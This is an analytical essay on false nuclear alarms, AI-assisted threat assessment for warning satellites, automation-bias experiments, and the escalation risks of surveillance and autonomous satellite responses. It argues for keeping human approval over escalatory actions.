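The 1967 alarm most resembles the loss of a warning satellite, because the sensors themselves seemed to be under attack. On 23 May, a solar storm disrupted the American warning radars in the far north, and the Air Force suspected Soviet jamming. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* explains that the North Pole was tilted towards the Sun as summer approached, so radio waves from the Sun could enter the radars' receivers.

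The suspicion followed from how planners thought about radar. Wainstein and colleagues write that an enemy could black out the radars, but commanders could treat the blackout as a possible sign of attack. The United States had no operational warning satellites yet to show whether missiles were rising.

Forecasters at NORAD's solar centre had been watching the Sun. According to National Geographic, the team took about ten minutes to identify the cause, while aircraft with nuclear weapons waited for orders. Accounts of what happened at each bomber base are missing, but EARTH Magazine reports that some crews may have gone as far as the runway. Several of the retired officers involved first told the story together in 2016.

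Automation would probably have helped most here. Within seconds, a program could compare interference at several radars with measurements of the Sun, and it could warn operators before a storm disrupted their equipment. Commanders would know that a solar storm might explain the interference before they began looking for a hostile cause, although the program could not rule out an attack during the storm.

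### Losing one of the two checks

When a warning satellite fails, the lack of a detection is no longer evidence that no missiles have been launched. During the 1979 false alarm, satellite data helped resolve the doubt in six to eight minutes. If the same false data had appeared just after an enemy disabled the satellites, officers might have had to wait 15 to 20 minutes for radars to show that there was no attack. A leader who planned to launch under attack might not have felt able to wait that long.

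Without satellites, false radar alarms would also become harder to dismiss. Suppose, for illustration, that satellites produce 50 false indications a year and radars five, that each lasts ten minutes, and that they occur independently. Commanders who required both sensors to agree would face a false warning about once a century, while those who relied on radar alone would face five a year. During a 30-day crisis, the chance of at least one false warning would rise from about one in 1,300 with both sensors to one in three with radar alone.

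Losing the satellite would also make commanders more suspicious, especially if they followed NORAD's Cold War practice of counting an unexplained outage as a sign of attack. An incidental attack on a satellite could therefore make an unrelated computer fault much more dangerous, because commanders might take the outage as support for a false radar alarm when it had only removed a means of checking that alarm.

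A state whose submarines would survive could keep the two-sensor rule during an outage and accept that it might be unable to launch before an attack landed. Other states would be more tempted to act on a single sensor.

Software could help by showing which launch areas the remaining satellites still covered, so that officers did not mistake missing data for evidence that nothing had been launched. It could also search for faults in the radar data. Officers recognised the false data in June 1980, but Hart and Goldwater later worried about whether those officers could have handled a real attack if false data had come first.

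### Safeguards or luck

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. The equipment had produced false data, but people had judged the data correctly, and "the total system worked properly". Starting the bombers' engines was a sensible way to protect them and did not commit anyone to an attack. Brown similarly assured Carter that human safeguards left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken".

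Other officials were more worried about the false alarms. GAO wrote in 1981 that they had "nearly caused an international crisis", and told Congress four years later that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent Carter a message calling such errors a "tremendous danger". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought Brezhnev's concern was reasonable and was disturbed by American complacency.

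The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officers might have reacted more strongly if the alarms had come during a serious dispute with Moscow or at the same time as a Soviet missile test. An overlap with a test was a realistic possibility, because the Soviet submarine missiles that caused a threat assessment conference in March 1980 flew only 11 weeks before the chip failed. If both had happened on the same night, officers who checked the sensors would have found real missiles. They could still have noticed that the numbers and paths did not match, but it would have taken longer.

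Sagan also thinks that blaming a cheap chip or a misplaced tape distracts from mistakes in the design of the whole system. The two alarms support this view. NORAD tested software on live computers because it had no separate ones, and it could not see its own outgoing messages. Bruce Blair, the nuclear command specialist, worried that planning to launch under attack weakens the safeguard of waiting for confirmation.

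The American cases are good evidence that the safeguards could handle a single technical error. Each time, officers had independent data, and several steps remained before a nuclear launch. The cases are much weaker evidence about several errors at once, or about an error during a war in which sensors are already failing. *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* (2016), a press release from the American Geophysical Union, quotes a scientist, Cohen, on how narrow the margin can be: "just enough preparation done just in time". The solar centre was a real safeguard, but the Air Force was lucky to have it by 1967.

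The Soviet case depended more on one person, though the radars provided a second check. DW quotes Dan Smith, then director of SIPRI, asking who would play Petrov's part in a world of AI.

Historians can also study only the alarms that ended without nuclear war, so the good outcomes are weak evidence of how likely a bad one was. Their record of those alarms is incomplete. Brown's memorandum to Carter mentioned a third false alert in May and June 1980 that the public did not learn about for decades. In 2022 the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* added details about an alarm in October 1979, when a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine missile. The aide who took the call wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

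False events were still occurring in 1985, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*. Most Russian and Chinese records remain closed. The missing cases may include many alarms that officers dismissed easily, which would strengthen the case for safeguards, or a few that came closer to disaster than any in the table. Even NORAD's secret files are an incomplete record of its computer errors, because nobody recorded them before June 1980. Its spokesmen estimated that such errors happened two or three times a year.

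## Presenting the assessment to those who decide

An alert about a warning satellite passes through several people before it reaches a leader. An analyst interprets the data, a duty officer decides whether to pass the result on, senior commanders judge how serious it is, and the leader hears a short briefing. Each person has to shorten the message for the next, and doubts are often the easiest part to cut, so the leader may hear a firm conclusion without learning how weak the evidence was.

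Armed forces are starting to automate parts of this work. Air Force Reserve Command describes STARCIS, a prototype in which large language models draft assessments and predictions for space intelligence analysts when a tactical report comes in. *Space Force wants artificial intelligence (AI) and cyber security*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes Kronos, a planned suite that would combine intelligence tools and command software for satellite operators.

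### The Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, invited companies to propose software that would assess threats from space and from missiles. The notice, DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, lists the data the software should combine: live video, satellite images, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports. Combining data this way, which analysts call fusion, could reveal that a satellite going silent, a foreign spacecraft manoeuvring and an intercepted message are all part of one event. People might miss the connection if the data were split among three offices.

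The engine must display new data within five seconds of its arrival, and DIU would prefer two. It should normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to 5 gigabytes. The time limit does not include the wait for an observation or the time people take to decide. When Cosmos 2612 closed in on ICEYE-X36, the public catalogue went nine and a half hours without a new position. An engine that relied on the catalogue would have shown the old position throughout that time, even if it met the five-second limit.

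The engine would attach a confidence score to each alert and support three ways of working. DIU does not define them, but the terms usually mean the following:

- With an analyst in the loop, a person reviews each alert before anyone acts on it.
- With a human on the loop, the software proceeds by itself while a person supervises and can step in.
- In an automated workflow, the alert goes ahead without review.

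Suppose the engine wrongly links a warning satellite's silence to a nearby Russian spacecraft. An analyst in the loop has a chance to catch the mistake before it spreads. A supervisor on the loop must spot it among many other alerts, and can probably only retract it if the engine forwards alerts within seconds. In an automated workflow, another program may already have acted on it.

That could happen because the engine would also send its results directly to command-and-control software. The notice does not specify what that software may do with them. Requesting another telescope observation would do little harm, but moving a satellite or alerting a missile-defence unit could alarm another government, and retracting the original alert would not undo that.

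DIU has asked for some useful safeguards. The engine must make its reasoning transparent and record where its data came from, and the supplier must document the models and training data so that the government can evaluate them. The engine must also store several years of data, which would help investigators reconstruct a mistake.

Other requirements are less reassuring. DIU wants "high-confidence notifications" about closely spaced objects even when the data are degraded, although poor data often justify only low confidence. It wants the engine to assign events to "specific threat actors, platforms, or patterns", but does not mention faults, debris or solar storms. Measurements of the Sun and a satellite's own telemetry are often the best evidence that nobody attacked. DIU does not list them among the data, though they might count as sensor feeds.

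Companies had until 24 September to respond, and DIU had apparently not announced a winner by early December. A successful prototype could lead to a larger production contract without another competition, so choices made for the prototype may carry over into production.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that China and Russia are also experimenting with AI decision support in their command structures, but it does not describe a Chinese or Russian system for judging threats in space. Its closest European example is Ukraine's Delta, which combines battlefield sensor data and is already in use. *NATO aims to spur space industry, help militaries by joining data marketplace* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026) reports that NATO is working on the supply of data by joining a marketplace, which officials expect to make information easier to sell and share.

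### How a conventional tool could affect a nuclear decision

DIU's notice does not mention nuclear weapons, and *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the engine mainly as a tool for missile defence. But a program that assesses threats to satellites and tracks missiles could easily influence the officers who assess nuclear warnings, because the same satellites are used for missile tracking and nuclear warning.

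In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a SIPRI paper, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer argue that AI can affect nuclear escalation even when it is not connected to nuclear weapons. It may speed up a conventional conflict until leaders have little time to correct a misunderstanding. It may also give advice whose reasoning nobody can follow. Even a tool that only describes events can push leaders towards an escalatory conclusion through its layout or choice of words. Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons do not prevent this, because the human may be relying on a misleading picture.

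Chernavskikh and Palayer expect the danger to depend on how a country organises its forces. Russia and the United States keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, so a mistaken assessment could quickly lead to a launch. States that store their warheads separately would need longer and have more chances to discover the mistake. They also point out that in France, Russia and the United States the leader can order a nuclear strike alone, while China may require a group to agree. If one person decides, there may be nobody else who can question a misleading briefing.

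Their argument is mostly theoretical, and they describe the subject as underexplored. They identify plausible ways an engine like DIU's could do harm, but do not establish how often those harms would occur or whether the benefits would outweigh them.

### One observation in several reports

Fusion can make a single error look like agreement between sources. Suppose a tracking program confuses two closely spaced objects and places a Russian spacecraft beside a warning satellite. The engine issues an alert. A language model uses the alert to draft an intelligence assessment, and a missile-defence display marks the satellite as threatened. A commander now has three reports of danger, all based on one mistaken track. A commander who treated them as independent would greatly overestimate the chance of an attack. The same would be true of treating two classifiers as independent when they share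 the same orbit records.

The record of data sources that DIU requires could prevent this if it stays attached to every summary. A display could then show "three reports, one observation". If the trackers corrected their mistake, the software could also withdraw everything based on it faster than officers could by telephone. But if a leader had heard the conclusion in a spoken briefing, a person would have to tell them about the correction.

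In *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao suggests running separate AI tools in parallel, training them on different data and never feeding one tool's output into another. This conflicts with the aim of fusion, which is to bring everything together. A reasonable compromise would be to have people or software with direct access to the sensors make at least one assessment outside the fusion engine. Officers exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by checking sensor data that had not passed through NORAD's faulty equipment.

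DIU also wants the results of analysis saved to train models. If analysts accepted a wrong label, later versions of the engine might learn it as correct.

### Time to decide

Suppose a satellite reports a missile launch 26 minutes before impact. The staff need eight minutes to assess the report and brief the leader, and an order takes five minutes to carry out. That leaves the leader 13 minutes to think. If software cuts the assessment and briefing to three minutes, the leader has 18.

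An earlier briefing gives the leader more time to decide only if the deadline stays at 21 minutes after the alert. Ground radars should confirm or contradict the alert within 11 to 16 minutes, so a leader who uses the full time will know the result. But a leader who receives a clear, confident briefing three minutes after the alert may feel obliged to respond within the next ten. That decision would come within 13 minutes of the alert, possibly before the radars had detected anything.

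Conventional war offers some evidence that armed forces use much of the time they save to do more rather than to deliberate longer. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, American software that combines data to identify targets. Using it, 20 people could match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq War. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

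A targeting staff's job is to find targets, however, whereas a leader considering nuclear weapons has strong reasons to wait. The abstract of *Devil on the Shoulder*, a 2026 conference talk, nevertheless argues that AI advice may push nuclear decision-makers towards aggression, partly by speeding up decisions to use force. It presents this as a baseline for a field where little is yet known.

When a warning satellite fails and no missile alert follows, leaders have hours or days to decide, so showing them the assessment a few minutes sooner matters much less. Speed is then most useful for ruling out hostile causes. For instance, an engine that received solar data could have explained the radar interference of 1967 before anyone alerted the bomber crews.

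### Whether people believe the machine

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns that people who often work with AI may stop checking it closely. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting advice that deserves trust. Either mistake can lead to deaths. In 2003, errors by the automated identification system of American Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the cruiser's crew had rejected the ship's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

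*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how advice affects people in a simple military task. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Each person had ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds to answer each. In most rounds they then received an opinion from what they believed was an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The opinion was right or wrong at random.

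People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of switching their answer after AI advice. This rose to 25 percent for those who knew somewhat more and fell to 16 percent for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But they counted every switch, including those from a wrong answer to a right one, so the figures don't measure how often the advice misled people.

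Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. Military training may explain the gap, but the public had taken the test three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI.

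Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that aversion is much more common than automation bias. The 45 percent figure is probably too high. They counted advice as followed only when someone switched answers, and their 516 cadet trials are close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. They therefore seem to have counted cadets as rejecting the AI's advice even when it supported a correct answer the cadets had already given.

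Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in training. The advice was equally unreliable in both cases, so the more reassuring description nearly doubled its influence without making it any better, although Kahn and colleagues treat the difference as a sign of sensible trust. An unjustified confidence score on an alert could have the same effect.

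Tao's experiment, done for an undergraduate thesis, resembled a nuclear decision more closely. Its 113 participants worked through five imagined crises between the United States and North Korea, with 105 seconds for each. They saw 25 warning indicators, and some also saw a risk assessment they believed came from an AI program. In the last crisis, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the assessment put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 percent and recommended striking first.

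Among participants whose AI program had been reliable until then, 31.4 percent launched a nuclear attack, compared with 8.8 percent of those without AI advice and 9.1 percent of those who had seen the program fail badly in an earlier crisis. The participants knew that the program used only the 25 indicators they could see for themselves, so its warning should have added little.

The groups were small. The percentages match 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44, and the true rate for the first group could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 49 percent. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and no group received the same warning from a human adviser, who might have been just as persuasive. Tao recommends letting operators experience failures in training. That may work, but the final crisis was a false alarm, so the experiment could not show whether the same participants would also ignore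 a correct warning.

Soldiers showed the opposite tendency in a larger experiment. The study, whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky (2026), one of its three researchers, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference, and the researchers found no automation bias. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield* likewise reports, based on realistic simulations, that people may not always take an AI tool's data into account.

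Both sets of results may be right. Tao's participants had just watched the program succeed four times, and Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more such errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Users may therefore become less prepared for a rare mistake as the engine's performance improves.

Distrust is also less safe in a satellite incident than in a decision about a strike. A soldier who doubts a targeting program will probably hold fire, but an officer who doubts a program's report of a harmless battery fault may go on suspecting an attack. None of these experiments tested whether frightened people accept reassurance from a machine, although automation would have to reassure them to calm a crisis.

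Officers' stated views on AI are even weaker evidence. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of officers at two American war colleges, who trusted AI more in strategic decisions when it had a non-lethal purpose, high precision and some human control. An engine that only gives advice might meet those conditions, but the survey did not measure whether officers would follow its advice.

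*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) simulated crises with AI models playing the leaders and found systematic differences between models. Computer Weekly notes that the study did not directly evaluate how people use AI advice, but the differences still matter to a buyer because two engines built on different models might describe the same incident with different urgency. Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, describe a workshop that examined how human and machine biases interact. The workshop included a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs, which is closer to what researchers need to test.

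### Two reports of the same incident

Imagine that an American warning satellite stops transmitting at 02:10 UTC during a tense week. A commander might receive this report:

> Probable attack, 87%.

The report does not make clear whether the attack is on the satellite or on the United States. It also gives no reason for the number and no hint of when anyone will know more. A better report of the same incident might begin like this:

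> 02:30 UTC. An early-warning satellite stopped transmitting at 02:10. The cause is unknown. No satellite or radar has detected a missile launch, but only one satellite now covers an area that two covered before. There is about a 25% chance that the satellite was attacked. The next update is at 02:45.

A table could follow for anyone with time to read it:

| Possible cause | Estimate | Evidence so far | Missing evidence and when it is due |
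|---|---|---|---|
| Fault on the satellite | 45% | The battery had been warming for six hours | Engineers' review of telemetry, 04:00 |
| Attack on the satellite | 25% | A Russian spacecraft passed within 60 km nine hours earlier | Telescope search for the spacecraft and any fragments, 03:15 |
| Fault in the ground station or radio link | 20% | The station changed its software yesterday | Attempt to make contact from another station, 02:40 |
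| Debris, solar storm or unknown | 10% | Solar particle counts are normal | Telescope search for fragments, 03:15 |

If the classifier learned from equal numbers of attacks and faults, its score must be adjusted to the base rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that it gives an 87 percent probability that a satellite failure was an attack. Officers who had expected one failure in 20 to be an attack that week should now put the probability at about 26 percent. If they had expected one in 100, the probability is about 6 percent, and if one in five, about 63 percent. The report should also give this range, because commanders may disagree about the base rate.

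The times in the last column may help as much as the probabilities. A commander who knows that another station will try to reach the satellite in ten minutes has a good reason to wait. The table also makes the report easier to challenge. Someone may know that the Russian spacecraft passes every month, or that the battery's temperature sensor has been faulty for years.

Longer explanations do not always help. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, and that people do better when a tool encourages them to check its results independently. The estimates in the table are also partly judgements, which a leader could mistake for measurements. Nobody appears to have tested this format on officers in a simulated nuclear crisis.

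If a missile alert arrived at 02:35, the leader would have no time to read the table. The briefing would have to begin by stating which sensors had detected the launch, which were out of action, and when the radars should be able to confirm it.

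## How surveillance and self-directed satellites look to the other side

Data that rules out an attack on a warning satellite may calm an American commander. But the sensors that collect it can look like preparation for war to Russian or Chinese officials, because the United States could use the same data to attack their satellites.

### Tracking and targeting

To clear a foreign spacecraft of suspicion, an analyst needs to know where it was and where it was heading, which is the same information a weapon crew needs to aim at a target.

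A missile fired at a satellite in low orbit finds its target with its own sensor shortly before impact, and must then correct any remaining error in the target's predicted position. If the sensor finds the target *t* seconds before impact and the prediction is off to one side by a distance *d*, the missile must change its velocity by about *d*/*t*. A sensor with a range of 300 kilometres and a closing speed of 10 kilometres a second leaves 30 seconds. By Buitrago Montenegro's estimates, a day-old public record of ICEYE-X36 was nearly always accurate to about a kilometre, an error that would require a correction of about 35 metres a second. A week-old record could be off by 32 kilometres, which would require a correction of more than 1,000 metres a second, probably too much for a small interceptor. The same public records were good enough to show which satellite had caused the approach in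 October.

Lasers that blind satellites also depend on surveillance. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (July 2026) reports that Russia began giving Peresvet lasers to its strategic missile divisions in 2018. The lasers can hide missile deployments by blinding satellites, but their crews must know when a satellite will pass overhead.

Better tracking is less useful against a geostationary warning satellite, whose position is already predictable, than against one that moves to avoid attack. In U.S. Space Command's *Live-fly exercise advances maneuver warfare concepts, contested logistics*, General Stephen Whiting warns that a "static, predictable orbit" makes a satellite easy to target. Frequent manoeuvres would make it harder to hit, but foreign software trained on its usual behaviour would flag each one as an anomaly. Manoeuvring in a crisis might therefore protect a state's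 satellites while alarming its opponent.

### September 2026: an exercise and an admission

Whiting was talking about Apollo Maneuvers 2026, Space Command's first exercise with real satellites, held in the first week of September. It included coordinated manoeuvres in low, medium and geosynchronous orbits. Albon reports that the last two Defense Support Program satellites took part just before they retired. A foreign observer could therefore have seen two nuclear warning satellites manoeuvre in the same week as other American spacecraft. Space Command published its account of the exercise on 8 September, after it ended. At a time of tension, the same moves might have looked like an attempt to protect the warning system before an American attack.

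Chinese state media took a hostile view of the American exercise even in a quiet week. In *新闻分析｜从太空实飞演习看美国太空军事化战略*, a Xinhua analysis, Tan (谭, 2026) warned of a security dilemma, in which each state's defensive measures give the other a reason to arm. In a state television commentary republished as 凤凰网's *外媒：“星球大战”已拉开帷幕* (2026), the military analyst Wei Dongxu went further, accusing Space Command of playing down the offensive side of the exercise. In Wei's view, American forces were practising how to monitor and damage other countries' satellites, using the X-37B spaceplane and "killer satellites". Wei offered no evidence beyond the published description, and state television has an interest in portraying the United States as the aggressor. But Wei treats watching satellites and attacking them as parts of one operation, and Chinese officers may well see them the same way.

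The suspicion became easier to justify on 14 September, when Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons". According to NTI, Meink did not say what they were, how they worked or when they reached orbit, and a Space Force spokesperson later said they could be used for both offence and defence. *US Space Force says it operates weapons in orbit* (Dinner, 2026) quotes the service as saying "our aim is deterrence".

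Weapons can deter an opponent that cannot locate them. But such weapons now give Russian and Chinese analysts a reason to suspect almost any American military satellite that comes close to one of theirs. American analysts have had the same problem for years. The Space Force fact sheet lists probable prototypes of Russian orbital weapons from five different years since 2017, and says the four most recent entered orbits matching those of American national security satellites.

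### When one side sees more

The United States can investigate an incident in orbit better than its rivals can. According to the Space Force fact sheet, China has at least ten satellites that observe other spacecraft, in addition to its sensors on the ground. The fact sheet describes Russian space technology as declining because of a lack of money and international isolation, and reports only 17 Russian launches in 2025. The Space Force has an interest in stressing Chinese strength, but Russia's dependence on a few ground sites is well known. Less than half of the geostationary ring is above the horizon at Russia's main telescope station for high orbits, in Tajikistan, so Russia needs observers elsewhere to watch the rest.

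Suppose that the United States and Russia each lose a warning satellite during a crisis, and that each initially sees a 20 percent chance of an attack. Assume for simplicity that any attack would involve a close approach. American sensors would notice one 95 percent of the time and Russian sensors 30 percent of the time. Neither country detects an approach. By Bayes' rule, the Americans should lower their estimate to about 1 percent, but the Russians only to about 15 percent. The Russians would have good reason to stay worried, even if both satellites had suffered ordinary faults.

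Raju and Wan find "unprecedented levels of worst-case scenario thinking" in how all three states view threats to their space systems. They also list the ability to attribute an attack as a factor in whether a conflict escalates. A state with few sensors has less evidence to counter its worst-case assumptions. Software can only partly make up for this, by helping the state choose where to point its telescopes and get more information from each observation.

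The state with better sensors can wrongly assume that its rival has the same information. If American data clearly showed that debris had hit a Russian warning satellite, officials in Washington might think that Moscow knew this too, and interpret a Russian nuclear alert as a threat when Russian leaders were simply afraid.

### Findings the other side cannot check

The United States could tell Russia what it had found, but a denial without evidence should do little to change Russian minds, because the United States would probably deny responsibility whether or not it had attacked the satellite.

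Governments already dispute each other's findings. Raju and Wan describe an American claim that China's 2021 hypersonic glider test demonstrated a weapon that could travel partway around the Earth to avoid warning radars. Chinese officials say they tested a reusable spacecraft. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘The West can’t stop me’* that after Cosmos 2612 approached ICEYE-X36, Washington accused Moscow of moving Cosmos 2612 there deliberately. Outsiders could test that accusation because both satellites' orbits were public, unlike those of American spy satellites such as USA 245.

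A more persuasive message would give the Russians something to observe for themselves. American officials might send the predicted positions of several new fragments and when each would come into view of a Russian telescope. If the fragments were there, Russian analysts could calculate their past orbits and check when the satellite had broken up. They still might not learn what had hit it, but they would have evidence that did not depend on trusting Washington. But the message would also reveal how well the United States tracks small objects.

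Routine American data are a poor substitute for a rival's own sensors. The United States can leave orbits out of its public catalogue and could stop updating it during a war. In a crisis, the companies in the Space Force's commercial reserve would work for the American military. A Russian analyst who relied on these sources would therefore depend on the suspected attacker for evidence. With better sensors of their own, Russia and China could resolve more false suspicions, but they could also aim at American satellites more accurately.

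Even if no other country trusts it, better American surveillance makes American leaders less likely to mistake a fault or a harmless approach for an attack. It does much less to prevent Russian or Chinese leaders from making the same mistake.

### Satellites that respond by themselves

A satellite that has to wait for instructions may react too late to a laser or a nearby spacecraft. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published a paper on how AI could help the Space Force avoid surprises in orbit. The paper explores onboard programs that could manage close encounters with other spacecraft, and recommends buying satellites with enough computing power to run and upgrade them. It also calls for "defining boundaries for on-orbit autonomy" and for rigorous tests that make the AI's behaviour auditable.

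The boundaries could depend on how the other side would interpret each response. The table gives four possible examples.

| Automatic response | Purpose | How it could look to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Close a shutter over the sensor | Protect it from a laser | Probably invisible, but the owner temporarily loses warning data |
| Move away | Avoid a collision or capture | An unexplained manoeuvre, possibly towards the other spacecraft |
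| Jam the other spacecraft's radio link | Stop its operators from controlling it | An attack |
| Damage the other spacecraft | Remove the threat | The start of a war in space |

A reasonable rule would let the program close a shutter or make one small evasive move, but require human approval for jamming or damage. The rule would slow some responses, but it would prevent a program from committing its government to an attack that no person had approved.

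The hardware is another reason for caution. In Kratos' *Autonomy On Orbit*, Phillip Cunio, an engineering professor at George Mason University, explains that processors in orbit are usually several generations behind the best ones on the ground. A satellite may also connect to its network only intermittently, so its data might not show that the other government had announced a manoeuvre, or that its own side had launched the approaching spacecraft.

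### Two satellites that flee towards each other

In a hypothetical case, a Russian inspection satellite has parked 50 kilometres behind an American warning satellite in geostationary orbit. Both carry programs that may move them without permission.

The American program decides to increase the distance. To pull ahead in orbit, a satellite must brake, because braking drops it into a lower orbit, which takes less time to complete. But the satellite initially falls back. If a satellite in a circular orbit changes its forward speed by Δ*v*, then after a time *t* it is ahead of its old position by

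*x* = (4 sin(*nt*)/*n* − 3*t*) Δ*v*,

where *n* is 2π divided by the orbital period. For a geostationary satellite that brakes by one metre per second, *x* is negative at first, and the satellite takes nearly five hours to return to its old position relative to the Russian craft. Only then does it draw ahead. For the first few hours, its escape looks like an approach.

The Russian program has the reverse of this problem. To drop back, its satellite must speed up, so it first moves forward, towards the American satellite.

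| Time after the American burn | Event | Distance apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The American satellite brakes by 1 m/s | 50 km |
| 30 minutes | The Russian program detects an approach at about 1 m/s and speeds up by the same amount to escape | 48 km |
| 1 hour | The American program detects an approach at about 1.8 m/s | 45 km |
| 3 hours | The satellites reach their closest point | 37 km |
| 24 hours | Both have drifted apart | About 570 km |

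If nobody interfered, the two satellites would be far apart the next day. But after an hour, the American program has moved its satellite away from a foreign spacecraft, which appears to have followed. The program's rules might classify this as pursuit and allow it to jam the Russian satellite's radio link. Neither government would have decided to do anything hostile, but the Russian controllers would lose contact with a satellite that last reported an American spacecraft manoeuvring towards it. The American controllers would receive an alert that a Russian spacecraft was chasing a nuclear warning satellite.

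Designers could avoid this mistake by having each program predict the whole path over the next day instead of reacting to the current closing speed. The prediction would show that both satellites were leaving. But it would fail if either satellite fired its engine again, and a hostile operator could disguise the start of an attack as an escape. A person should therefore review any second response. In this example the satellites never come closer than about 37 kilometres, so the controllers would have had time for that review.

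Testing one side's program alone, as in the simulated escapes from Russia's Luch satellites, would probably not reveal the problem. Real exercises are more informative. *True Anomaly Details ‘Space Pursuit’ in Victus Haze Mission* (Jewett, 2026) describes the Space Force's Victus Haze mission, in which one company's spacecraft pursued another's in orbit. *1 private spacecraft intercepts another on Space Force's groundbreaking 'Victus Haze' mission* (Dinner, 2026) calls it the Space Force's first tactical intercept of an orbital target. But both spacecraft were part of the same American mission. Rivals are unlikely to share their programs for a joint test, which would reveal how their satellites respond to an attack.

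### A nuclear weapon in orbit

The US Defense Intelligence Agency published its 2026 edition of *Challenges to Security in Space* on 26 October. The next day, China's *Global Times* published a critical article, *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats* (Deng, 2026). The agency's report covers Russia's development of a satellite that could carry a nuclear weapon. *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026) quotes the report's warning that such a weapon could cause "rapid and sudden loss or degradation of thousands of satellites".

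In November, German public media cited intelligence sources who thought Russia might launch a nuclear-armed satellite before the end of the year (Höller, 2026, *Russia may launch nuke-laden satellite by year's end, German report warns*). The Kremlin dismissed the German reports on 23 November (The Moscow Times, 2026, *Kremlin Dismisses Reports About Alleged Nuclear-Armed Satellite Launch*). Russia had already denied the broader accusation that the United States made in 2024.

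Surveillance cannot easily settle this dispute. Telescopes and radars can track a satellite and estimate its size, but they usually cannot show whether it contains a warhead. The accusation could make any large Russian satellite in an unusual orbit look more dangerous, and a program that recognised the orbit as unusual would provide no information about the satellite's payload.

Paul Dean, who runs NTI's nuclear policy programme, expects that a country with such a weapon would probably use it in a war, because its opponent would otherwise destroy it. Kroenig and Massa's criticism of "use it or lose it" partly applies here. Russia would not have to choose between firing an orbital weapon and being disarmed, because it could still retaliate with its missiles and submarines. But a nuclear explosion in space might kill nobody directly, and Russian leaders could persuade themselves that it was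 a limited step. *US 'not prepared' to respond to nuclear attacks in space, report says* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a war-gaming study which concluded that the United States has no tested response to such an attack.

### Would many small warning satellites be safer?

The Pentagon's plan to replace a few large warning satellites with many small ones should make the loss of any one satellite less frightening. If the first three tranches were all in orbit together, there would be 154 tracking satellites. Losing one would reduce that number by less than 1 percent, and others could usually watch the same area.

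Failures would also become routine. If each satellite failed at random once every ten years on average, a constellation of 154 would have about 15 failures a year, whereas a group of six would have one roughly every 20 months. Operators would learn more about ordinary faults and could better estimate how often they occur. After one failure, the chance of another within a day would be about one in 24, compared with one in 730 for the group of six, so two failures on one day would be much weaker evidence of an attack. An enemy that wanted to blind the United States would have to disable many satellites, and could hardly make that look like chance. However, a software error shared by identical satellites might also disable many at once.

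Surveillance programs would have more to check with 154 satellites than with six. If they compared each satellite with 500 foreign spacecraft, they would screen 77,000 pairs instead of 3,000, and a false positive rate of 1 percent would produce about 770 false alarms per scan instead of about 30. Each alarm would matter less, but an enemy might exploit this by disabling a few satellites among the ordinary failures. It might also consider attacks on single satellites less provocative and so be more willing to make them.

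A large constellation of tracking satellites can discourage missile attacks because an attacker would need dozens of missiles and would reveal itself long before it had finished. Whether the price of the missiles would also discourage an attack is less clear. In *Space Force officer shares intelligence on threats to space systems*, Chief Master Sergeant Ron Lerch argues that missiles costing millions of dollars each are too expensive to use against large constellations. But the tracking satellites in Tranche 3 cost nearly $50 million each on average, so a missile at a fifth of that price would be good value for the attacker if it hit.

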